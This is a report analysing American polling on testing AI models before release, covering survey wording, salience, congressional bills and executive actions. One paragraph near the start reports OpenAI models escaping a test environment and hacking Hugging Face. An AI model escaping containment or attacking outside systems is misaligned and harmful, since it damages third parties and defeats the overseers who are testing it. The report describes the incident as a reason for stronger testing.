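# Public support for testing AI before release, and why AI ranks low among voters' priorities

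## What pre-deployment testing is, and the difference between supporting a policy and caring about it

Pre-deployment testing means checking an AI model for dangerous abilities or failures before its developer releases it to users. About seven in ten Americans, and more in some polls, say that companies should have to test powerful models first. But when the polling company Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, only about 1% name technology. Both results can be true because people can agree with a policy when a pollster describes it without bringing up the subject themselves or putting it ahead of everything else. A politician who looks at only one of these results could overestimate how many votes the issue would win or overlook the public's support for testing.

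### What a test involves

The developer gives evaluators a finished or nearly finished version of the model, sometimes with its safeguards off so that they can see the full range of its abilities. They then give it tasks. To check for hacking ability, they might give it a program with a hidden flaw and see whether it finds the flaw and writes code to exploit it. To check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, they might ask it to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. They score the results against a threshold, ideally one they set beforehand. Someone then decides whether to release the model, add safeguards, limit it to certain customers or hold it back.

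Evaluators also look for harm that a model might do without being asked. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The incident set off a new push for safety measures, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It also exposed a weakness in testing "before release", since the damage happened while the company was still testing.

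The main government tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 the government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presented the agreements as a sharp change of course for the administration. According to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, the agreements allow tests in classified settings, and a task force includes specialists from across the federal government.

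A month later President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a narrower procedure. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs federal agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they pick with the government. (An unsigned draft had 90 days, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.) A high score brings closer government attention, but the order doesn't provide for a ban. The definition also doesn't cover a model that is poor at hacking but good at,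 say, helping to design a pathogen.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects to the procedure on technical grounds, because the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, with no outsider able to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. These centers take no money from the developers. The extra step would take time, but the centers already have defense contracts, secure facilities and the right staff.

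### Four policies under one name

"Testing" can refer to at least four policies that would affect a company very differently, but poll questions often treat them as one.

The mildest form is voluntary testing. A company tests its own model, or agrees to let the government test it, and can stop at any time. The CAISI agreements and the executive order both fall into this category. If the results are bad, the company still decides whether to release the model.

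A law can go further and require developers to run tests and publish the results, while still leaving the release decision to them. The pressure then comes from customers, journalists and courts, who can see a bad result. The amount of pressure depends on how much detail the law makes companies publish.

In an independent review, outside experts test the model or check the company's own tests. The review can be voluntary or compulsory. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in which they promised internal controls and independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball noted that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it. In December the six agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by January 31, 2027, as Stan (2026) reported in *White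 House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the agreed deadlines are not tied to the release of any particular model, so a company could keep all of these promises and still release a model that no outsider had tested.

The strictest policy gives the government power to keep a model off the market. Under a licensing system, a company may not release a model until a regulator says yes. Under a simple blocking power, it may go ahead unless the regulator says no. Three bills in Congress divide along these lines, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

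- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create full licensing, with approval before each release.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before the company used them internally as well as before public release, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that looked unacceptably dangerous. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.
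- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards.

MONITOR and FRONTIER leave the testing itself to independent organizations, so they combine outside review with a government veto. OpenAI also mixed the categories when it asked Congress in September for mandatory rules. According to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company's list included testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates".

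This makes a single poll number hard to translate into a policy. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a Gallup survey in which 72% of US adults said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, 48% said the government should and 37% said each company should. People could evidently pick more than one answer, since the shares add up to far more than 100%. Gallup asked who should do the testing, but not whether the law should require tests or what should happen to a model that does badly. Someone among the 72% might be content with the auditors of the White House accord, or might want the MONITOR Act.

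### What the law requires in December 2026

No federal law in the United States requires a developer to test an AI model before releasing it, and Executive Order 14409 states that its testing section does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and, with each new frontier model, a summary of the catastrophic risks they assessed, but it sets no standard that a model must pass. The European Union's stricter AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and to reduce the risks they find. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers,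 but a developer does not need its permission to release a model.

Washington's handling of model releases has changed a good deal in practice since May 2026, though little on paper. That month, *Milken-Harris Poll* (Kornbluh and Rodney, 2026) mentioned reports that Trump was considering a government review of models before release. Days after the June order, the Commerce Department put export controls on new Anthropic models. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities in its Fable 5 model (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the result as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5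 export restrictions*). That same week, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted. The company added that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026).

Sources dispute how far this amounts to compulsory approval. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding who could use the newest models, while a White House official denied that it approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Officials finished the voluntary framework in August and planned to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still secret on September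 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained secret on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it, starting with which models it covers. Conner calls the arrangement de facto licensing, as does the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which describes it as voluntary "in name only".

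The label fits the events of June better than it fits the order. Anthropic and OpenAI both learned that the government could narrow a launch without a licensing statute. But a licensing system normally has criteria that applicants can read and refusals that they can challenge, and here the public can see neither. The legal basis is also weak. An analysis in Just Security argued in June that the administration could not lawfully impose mandatory licensing without authority from an existing statute or a new one, and that the courts would quickly block any attempt. Besides the three December bills, Senate negotiators were working in September on one that would let Washington block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of these had become law by early December, so poll respondents who want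 the government to require testing are still asking for a requirement that does not exist.

### Direction, strength and salience

A woman might think companies should test AI models before release, but vote based on the price of groceries. The direction of her opinion is the side she takes, which here is support for testing. Its strength is how firmly she holds it, which shows in whether she changes her mind when told that testing would slow down new medicines or help China catch up. Its salience is how much she thinks about the issue and factors it into her choices, which in her case is hardly at all.

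People easily confuse the strength of an opinion with its salience. A voter may firmly support testing AI before release and still never think about it when voting, just as someone can strongly oppose drunk driving without ever having chosen a senator because of it.

A rough calculation, which nobody actually does in their head, shows how low salience affects a vote. Suppose a voter divides 100 points of importance among all the issues she cares about, giving 60 to prices and 1 to AI testing. For each issue, she rates how much better one candidate is than the other, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the largest possible difference), and multiplies that rating by the points. Candidate A opposes testing and candidate B supports it, so B earns the full 1 × 1 = 1 point. She also thinks A would do slightly better on prices, by 0.1, so A earns 60 × 0.1 = 6 points. If nothing else separates them, she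 votes for A, even though she disagrees with A on testing. Testing would decide her vote only if she saw almost no difference between the candidates on prices, or if testing mattered more than six times as much to her as it does.

Surveys measure each of these properties with a different kind of question. Asking people whether they support or oppose a policy measures direction. To measure strength, pollsters offer "strongly" and "somewhat" as answers, or describe the policy's costs and ask again. To measure salience, they ask people to name the country's top problem or the main reason for their vote. The woman in Ohio is among the seven in ten who back testing, but not among the 1% who name AI as the country's top problem. Someone who would rank AI fifth isn't counted in the 1% either, which is one limit of asking only about the top problem.

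### How to read a poll figure

A pollster questions a sample, often about 1,000 people, and uses it to estimate what all adults think. If chance alone decides who gets into the sample, the likely error is easy to work out. The usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* is the number of people in the sample. In about 95 of 100 such samples, the result will land within that distance of the truth. With 1,000 people and a share of 70%, the margin is just under 3 percentage points. For a share of 1% it is about 0.6 points, which sounds precise until one remembers that 1% of the sample is ten people. If the figure rises from 1% to 2% between two polls of this size, that is right at the edge of what luck can produce. Subgroups are shakier. Among 300 Republicans in the same sample, an even split carries a margin of nearly 6 points.

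Samples never match the population exactly, so pollsters weight them. If college graduates make up half the sample but only 40% of adults, the pollster counts each graduate as 0.8 of a person and everyone else as 1.2. Weighting corrects imbalances in traits the pollster has measured, such as age, education or past vote, but not in other traits, and it somewhat increases the margin of error. Many online polls use an opt-in panel, a pool of volunteers who take surveys. If these volunteers are keener on technology than other people of the same age and schooling, weighting by age and schooling will not remove that bias. The margin-of-error formula also assumes random selection, so using it for an opt-in poll means assuming that the weights have made the volunteers behave like a random sample.

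The margin of error doesn't include errors that come from the question. In the Gallup survey, support for testing before release was 24 points lower with the government as the tester than with independent experts. That gap is too large for sampling error to plausibly explain.

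## What polls find about testing AI before release

In polls, about seven to nine in ten Americans support some form of AI testing before release. These figures are not fully comparable, because some pollsters asked about publishing test results and others about blocking a model, and some let people answer "not sure" while others made them take a side. The most useful comparisons come from surveys in which the same people were asked about several proposals, or one question was repeated over several years.

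### Polls of all adults

Gallup's finding of 72% support for testing by independent experts comes from a survey it ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technological competition between the United States and its rivals. Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* gives the interview dates as April 25 to May 5, 2025. When asked to choose between two priorities for the government, 80% chose keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI then develops more slowly, while 9% chose developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Vigers and Lall report that 79% of the sample thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so most of those who chose the rules, at least 59% of the sample, must have thought this too.

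Gallup didn't specify the rules or ask which ones respondents had in mind, and respondents chose to "maintain" rules when no federal law required any testing. Nearly all respondents (97%) agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules of some kind. They differed on who should write them: 54% named the government, 53% named companies working together, and 16% would let each company write its own.

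Gallup and SCSP surveyed 3,152 adults in June 2026. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that more people call themselves knowledgeable about AI (68%, up from 60%) and that trust in AI has hardly changed. The summary gives no new figure for testing, so the 72% figure dates from before the executive order and the escape of OpenAI's models.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports higher support. The polling company interviewed 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, 2026, about three proposals. Of those adults, 89% supported making AI companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, including 55% who supported it strongly. Another proposal, requiring outside evaluators to review those systems before deployment, also had 89% support, with 53% strongly in favor. Fewer, 80%, supported giving the federal government authority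 to block a system "found to pose a risk", with 45% strongly in favor.

Verasight counted every respondent as either for or against these proposals. Even people who had never thought about the subject had to lean one way, and the word "safety" makes it easy to lean in favor. Verasight also asked the same respondents who should generally have the final say when the government and an AI company disagree about safety. This time they could say they weren't sure, and 35% did, while 49% chose the government and 16% the companies. The questions also differ in content, but the gap between 80% and 49% is a good reason not to assume that everyone in the 80% was convinced.

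Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Such standards might not require testing before release, since a company could certify its own compliance or prove it afterwards. A more relevant question offered four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. That would go further than any of the three bills in Congress, which regulate companies' models without halting work on them across the industry.

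### Polls about the White House's plan

In spring 2026, when news broke that the White House was considering a review of AI models before release, two organizations that favor such rules polled people about it within days of each other.

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, polled 1,000 Americans with YouGov on May 7. *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reports that 82% of voters supported the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety, 4% opposed it and 14% were neutral. Asked what the tests should look for, 88% of voters wanted them to cover risks to national security and 87% wanted them to cover effects on children and families. Majorities also wanted tests for each of eleven listed harms, including scams and damage to mental health. The executive order that Trump signed the following month focuses on hacking, which is much narrower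 than the testing these voters had in mind.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, surveyed only Republicans. The polling company Morning Consult interviewed 750 Republican voters for it on May 8–10, with a margin of error of 4 points. The results, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), include a question that sets three policies side by side. Asked which approach they preferred for advanced AI, 71% said the law should require independent security testing, 17% said companies should test their own systems voluntarily, and 12% wanted no testing standards of either sort. The same voters gave higher numbers to proposals that came without an alternative:

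- 77% supported the plan, attributed to Trump, to let the federal government test advanced systems for national security risks before release.
- 85% supported compulsory audits by independent third parties.
- 81% said the government should have authority to delay a release if national security experts found a serious cybersecurity or biological threat.

Two of the answers are hard to reconcile. On the three-way question, 216 of the 750 voters rejected a legal requirement and chose voluntary testing or none. Two questions later, the pollster asked how the government should approach risky AI systems. Half of the sample chose a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies to new medicines, 41% chose government approval before release, and only 69 people chose "neither". At least 147 people, a fifth of the sample, must have rejected mandatory testing and then chosen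 a mandatory government check. The second question did not offer voluntary testing, so voters who preferred it could only avoid choosing a mandatory check by answering "neither".

A poll by the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that also favors regulation, found lower support. According to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 68% were in favor of a formal government review that the most advanced models would go through before their wide release.

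### The Maryland surveys

Most polls ask people for their opinions without briefing them first. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to find out what people would think after hearing the case on each side. Respondents read a briefing on a proposal in Congress, rate how convincing they find arguments for and against it, and then make a recommendation. Experts from each side of the debate check beforehand that the briefing is accurate and that the arguments are the strongest available.

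The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that, after considering arguments for and against regulation, 79% of respondents wanted AI programs to pass a government test before anyone could put them into use. The survey questioned 1,202 adults between July 30 and August 7, 2025. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including that too much caution will hurt innovation and that private companies can deal with risks faster than the government can. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favor convincing, including that it is better to prevent serious harm than to react to it afterwards. At least 38% of the sample must therefore have found an objection convincing and still supported the test. A pollster who only asks whether people support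 or oppose testing can't distinguish them from people who have never heard a counterargument.

The proposal covered AI programs that make decisions with large effects on people's lives, in areas such as health care, banking, hiring, criminal justice and welfare. A bank's program for judging loan applications would be included. The government would test these programs for illegal or biased decisions and for security weaknesses. Respondents didn't read about general-purpose models that could help someone design a pathogen, which are a different problem. The survey is therefore good evidence that people accept a strict form of testing, in which a program that fails stays off the market, but applying that result to the models Congress is now debating requires a further inference.

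The program asked about the same test in March 2024 and February 2026. It also asked about government audits of AI programs already in use. In the 2025 version, companies would have to fix any problems the government found.

| Proposal and group | March 2024 | July–August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before use, all adults | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Democrats | not given | 81% | 82% |
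| Republicans | not given | 84% | 78% |
| Government audits of programs in use, all adults | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Democrats | not given | 78% | 77% |
| Republicans | not given | 82% | 73% |

The 2026 figures come from a national survey of 2,509 adults, which the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) describes together with a much larger survey of competitive states and districts. The program describes the briefings and arguments as part of its earlier, in-depth surveys, so the 2026 respondents seem to have answered shorter questions without them. Support for the test barely differed between the earlier and 2026 surveys, so a balanced briefing seems to have little effect on overall support. Republican support for audits fell by 9 points, which is more than chance would usually produce, but because the format also changed, the drop may not mean that Republicans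 changed their minds.

Between May 27 and June 25, 2026, the program put the same questions to 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts. Majorities of both parties supported the test in all 39 places, and overall support ran from 71% to 85%. District samples had only 400 to 500 people, and margins of error reached 7.6 points, so the results would spread over much of that range even if true support were 78% everywhere. Support for audits varied more, from 58% to 77%.

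The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* almost certainly describes this survey. It reports that battleground voters want a government-designed test to ensure that AI models are safe, and suggests that lawmakers will face growing pressure to act. The program's question was narrower, covering only AI programs that make critical decisions. The program also chose its 2026 questions because the proposals in them had already won majorities in both parties, so broad agreement across the battlegrounds was likely. The survey adds evidence that this agreement extends to places where elections are close.

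All the Maryland samples come from opt-in panels, and only about 8% of people invited to the 2025 survey took part. People willing to read a policy briefing may be more patient with government than other people are, and weighting can't correct for that.

### Does support fall as the government gets more power?

The table sorts the results by how far each proposal would go.

| Type | Proposal | Survey | Support |
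|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems | Verasight, adults, June 2026 | 89% |
| Disclosure | Companies tell the government, if asked, how they trained decision-making AI | Program for Public Consultation, adults, 2025 | 74% |
| Independent review | Outside evaluators review the most powerful systems before deployment | Verasight, adults, June 2026 | 89% |
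| Independent review | Companies meet independent safety standards, even if development slows | Quinnipiac University Poll, adults, September 2026 | 86% |
| Independent review | Third parties audit advanced AI companies | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Republican voters, May 2026 | 85% |
| Government or required testing | The White House vets AI systems for safety | Institute for Family Studies, voters, May 2026 | 82% |
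| Government or required testing | The law requires independent testing (chosen over voluntary testing or none) | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Republican voters, May 2026 | 71% |
| Government or required testing | The government formally reviews the most advanced models before wide release | Star-Telegram, AI Policy Institute poll | 68% |
| Approval or blocking | The government may delay a system that experts find seriously dangerous | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Republican voters, May 2026 | 81% |
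| Approval or blocking | The government may block a system found to pose a risk | Verasight, adults, June 2026 | 80% |
| Approval or blocking | Decision-making AI must pass a government test before use | Program for Public Consultation, adults, February 2026 | 78% |

Support falls a little as the proposed powers get stronger. Verasight's poll gives the clearest evidence because it asked the same people about each power in the same format. Support was 9 points lower for a power to block release than for disclosure or review, and strong support fell by about as much. Among Republican voters in the Morning Consult poll, support was 4 points lower for a power to delay release than for audits. But the table as a whole doesn't show this decline. Its two lowest figures are for required testing and formal review, which are milder than a power to block.

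The format of the question seems to matter more than the strength of the policy. In the Morning Consult poll, 85% supported compulsory audits when voters could only support or oppose them, while 71% chose compulsory testing when voluntary testing was also an option. Support was 14 points lower when a milder alternative was offered, a larger difference than the drop associated with a government veto in Verasight's poll. The AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions, which make voters pick between two stated policies, also suggest that voters prefer rules to no rules. In June 2026, likely voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

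Both questions about delaying or blocking a system also told respondents that somebody had already found it dangerous. Few people would want to release such a system, and those who agree to stop it may still oppose requiring a permit for every new model. A licensing law would delay safe models too, and would sometimes reject one by mistake. The Maryland question comes closest to licensing, and its 78% is impressive for such a strict policy, but again it covers loan and hiring programs. The question about FDA-style review covers "risky AI systems" in general, but it didn't offer Republican voters a weaker form of oversight.

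People care a good deal about who does the testing, as the gap between independent experts and the government in Gallup's survey showed. An October 2026 poll found a similar result when it let people name up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 48% named independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% the AI companies. Yet 80% in Verasight's poll would let the government block a risky system. The simplest explanation is that many people want outsiders to examine the model and the government to act on what they find. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would divide the work in roughly this way, although none of these pollsters described such a division to respondents.

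### Party and age

Republicans and Democrats differ much less over testing AI than over regulating it in general. Among Americans overall, 66% wanted more regulation of AI in Navigator Research's poll. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% of the 1,320 adults it surveyed in June and July said the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held that view in a survey of 2,140 adults on September 24–28 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago.

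| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Support White House vetting (Institute for Family Studies) | 79% (Harris voters) | 90% (Trump voters) |
| Require decision-making AI to pass a government test (Program for Public Consultation, 2026) | 82% | 78% |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Vigers and Lall) | 88% | 79% |
| Support a formal government review before wide release (Star-Telegram) | 76% | 64% |
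| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 74% | 61% |
| Say the government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 80% | 58% |
| Say AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% |

Some of the gap in the lower rows has little to do with AI. A Democrat asked in 2026 whether the government has done enough is also judging a Republican administration. The parties have fought over "regulation" for decades, whereas most people already accept safety tests for cars and medicines. In the AP-NORC survey, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans rated aims such as keeping AI under human control as very or extremely important.

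Mentioning Trump or the White House can reverse the partisan gap in support for testing. When the Institute for Family Studies described vetting as a White House proposal, Trump voters were 11 points more favorable than Harris voters. When it asked about tests for national security and family well-being without mentioning the White House, the two groups were equally supportive. The AI Policy Institute asked about a review by "the government", and Democrats were 12 points more supportive than Republicans. In *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, Rocco presents the Morning Consult results as a sign that Republican voters agree with Trump on AI safeguards. He may be right, but several of the questions named Trump, so some respondents may have been agreeing with him more than with the policy. Despite these differences, large majorities on both sides supported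 testing in all of these polls.

People who belong to neither party may be the least supportive. In the 2025 Maryland survey, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats supported the government test, but only 79% of all respondents did, so support among everyone else must have been well below that. If independents made up a fifth of the sample and the parties split the rest evenly, about 65% of independents supported the test. Navigator also found lower support among independents, at 56%, than in either party. Plausibly, people who avoid parties also follow politics less and so have weaker views on any policy, though none of these surveys tests that explanation.

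In the same survey, Republicans were slightly more favorable to the test than Democrats were, but support was lower in the most Republican states (74%) than in the most Democratic ones (85%). Each group of states had about 300 respondents, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. A senator from a very Republican state who looked only at national figures for Republicans would overestimate support at home by about 10 points, though support there would still be about three to one.

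Age affects how strongly people support testing more than whether they support it. In Verasight's poll, 63% of people aged 65 and over strongly supported making companies publish test results, against 47% of those under 30. The Institute for Family Studies found vast majorities for vetting in each generation from baby boomers to Gen Z. Yet young people are the most pessimistic about AI itself. In the 2026 Gallup survey with Bentley University, 47% of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good (Gallup, 2026). They are also at least as likely as older people to tell Annenberg that the government has done too little (74% of those under 30, 70% of those 65 and over). Their milder support for disclosure may come from doubt that publishing test results would change anything, or from a habit of giving less emphatic answers, but the published figures don't show which.

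### Changes since 2023

Americans, especially young adults, have grown more worried about AI since 2023, while support for testing it has stayed level. In the Bentley-Gallup series, the share of adults under 30 who saw more harm than good in AI was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024 and 36% in 2025, before jumping to 47%. Over nearly two years of growing worry, support for a government test before use went from 81% to 78% in the Maryland program's polling, a change too small to mean much.

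Support probably had little room to grow. In 2024, when many people had barely used a chatbot, four in five already supported testing AI before release, and the rest included people who dislike all regulation. New worries could make existing supporters more committed without adding many new ones, and a poll question that only counts supporters wouldn't measure that change.

Support has had more room to rise on questions where it started lower. In Navigator's polls, the share wanting more regulation rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. In Annenberg's, the share saying the government had done too little went from 65% in the early spring of 2026 to 68% in the summer, with most of the rise among Republicans (from 53% to 58%). Annenberg interviewed largely the same people both times, which makes small shifts easier to detect, but the overall change was still within the range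 that chance could produce.

### Evidence from other countries

People outside the United States also support AI rules, though there is little evidence about testing specifically. In the broadest comparison, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. On average, people in all seven countries agreed that AI requires regulation. Agreement was highest in China, the UK and the US and lowest in India and South Africa.

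The researchers then ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents saw several pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and picked the one they preferred from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether the government or the companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could work out how much each one added to a proposal's chance of winning. Proposals aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. The choice between government and company control mattered about a quarter as much.

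This 12-point gap is much smaller than the 80% to 9% split in Gallup's survey, but the two aren't directly comparable, since a respondent in the experiment who cares about safety may still pick the other proposal because of who would run it. Unlike a yes-or-no poll, the experiment shows that people who want safety first care much less about whether the government or the companies provide it. This is the difference between a testing law and a voluntary agreement.

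Respondents in the US, the UK, Germany and China preferred government control, while Brazilians leaned slightly toward letting technology companies regulate themselves, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to private bodies when they think the state is poorly equipped to manage a complicated technology. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, more modest in India, and too weak in China to distinguish from chance. According to the researchers, the US government's approach at the time fitted public preferences worst. The White House turned toward testing five months later.

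None of the experiment's invented proposals mentioned testing AI before release. The experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and war, where the dangers are more familiar than those of a new general-purpose model. In the workplace version, the overall preference for government control disappeared.

In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analyzed a German telephone survey of 1,506 people, which the government commissioned in June 2023, before the EU adopted its AI Act. They used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers help to predict which others. Whether someone wanted legal requirements for AI depended strongly on whether they thought the EU's planned rules were appropriate, too strict or too lax, and also on their politics. By contrast, Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study found no link between left-right ideology and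 support for regulation.

The different measures may account for some of this. The German study sorted people by the party they intended to vote for, and voters can adopt their party's position on an EU law wherever they fall on a left-right scale. In the German model, Cremaschi and colleagues also allowed political leanings to influence opinions about AI but not the reverse, so the model can show that politics and support for AI rules went together in Germany in 2023, but not that politics was the cause.

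## How firm the support is: wording, knowledge and trade-offs

Most Americans who support testing AI before release still support it after a pollster lists the objections. But many of them have thought little about the subject, and the size of the majority depends heavily on how the question is asked. Support is roughly 60% to 70% when questions give both sides and allow a "not sure" answer, well below the highest published figures. One hostile description of a California safety bill led more respondents to oppose the bill than support it.

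### Eight questions to the same voters

On June 10–11, 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters eight questions about federal oversight of AI. It recruited them from opt-in online panels and weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. The institute reports a margin of error of 4.2 points, compared with about 3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size. The poll is therefore at best about as precise as a random sample of 540 people.

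The figures below come from AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which includes the full wording.

| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative | Not sure | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice between two approaches** | | | | | |
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% | 82% | 77% |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% | 74% | 62% |
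| Formal review like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% | 76% | 64% |
| Required review before release, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% | 70% | 62% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% | 67% | 61% |
| **Support or oppose one proposal** | | | | | |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% | 72% | 72% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% | 15% | 64% | 66% |
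| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% | 56% | 65% |

The question with the highest support was also the easiest to support. Voters read that mandatory standards would help prevent bioweapons and stop AI from evading human control, but they read no argument for having no regulation. The institute's report says its forced choices pair each option with its strongest objection, but this one did not. The three questions about single proposals gave an argument from each side, and support for those proposals ranged from 59% to 71%.

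The mildest policy, the existing program in which companies let government experts test their models, had the least support. At least 12% of the sample must have supported a law that compels testing but not this program. One likely reason is that the government runs the tests in the program, whereas companies would run them under the bill. Gallup's respondents were also less keen on having the government run the tests, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Americans' trust in their government to regulate AI responsibly at 31%, the lowest of any country surveyed. Support for the bill was 16 points higher than for the program among Democrats and 7 points higher among Republicans. Some Democrats may have taken "the federal government" to mean the Trump administration.

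Support is weakest among young voters. In AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), voters under 35 supported a formal review process by only 44% to 35%, while those aged 65 and over supported it by 74% to 12%. Half of the under-35s preferred required review to voluntary review. The under-35 group had only 215 people, so these figures are rough, but support was far below the 84% of under-30s who supported outside review in Verasight's poll, which had no "not sure" option.

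The institute's report also mentions split-sample experiments, in which random parts of a sample see different wordings, but the crosstabs show about 1,007 people answering each of the eight questions. Someone who has just endorsed one kind of oversight may endorse the next to stay consistent, so support could look steadier across wordings than if each person had answered only one question.

One of the report's charts is easy to misread. Its columns are headed "Democrats" and "Republicans", but the lower figure comes first on every line, so 83% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans appear to want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. The report's tables and text give the correct figures, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. The column headings are wrong for eight of the chart's 15 lines.

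The report also calls partisan differences "negligible" and gives the widest gap as 11 points, on export controls, but the tables show wider ones. Democrats were 12 points more favorable than Republicans to a drug-style review and 17 points more likely to choose a ban on more powerful AI over no regulation. Support for the bill requiring tests before release, though, was the same in both parties.

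### How the alternative changes the answer

The institute also asked voters about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's until research showed they would be safe. Voters chose the ban over no regulation by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory standards, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. At least 42% of the sample therefore preferred the ban to no regulation but not to standards. Campaigners for and against the ban could each truthfully cite a figure that suits them.

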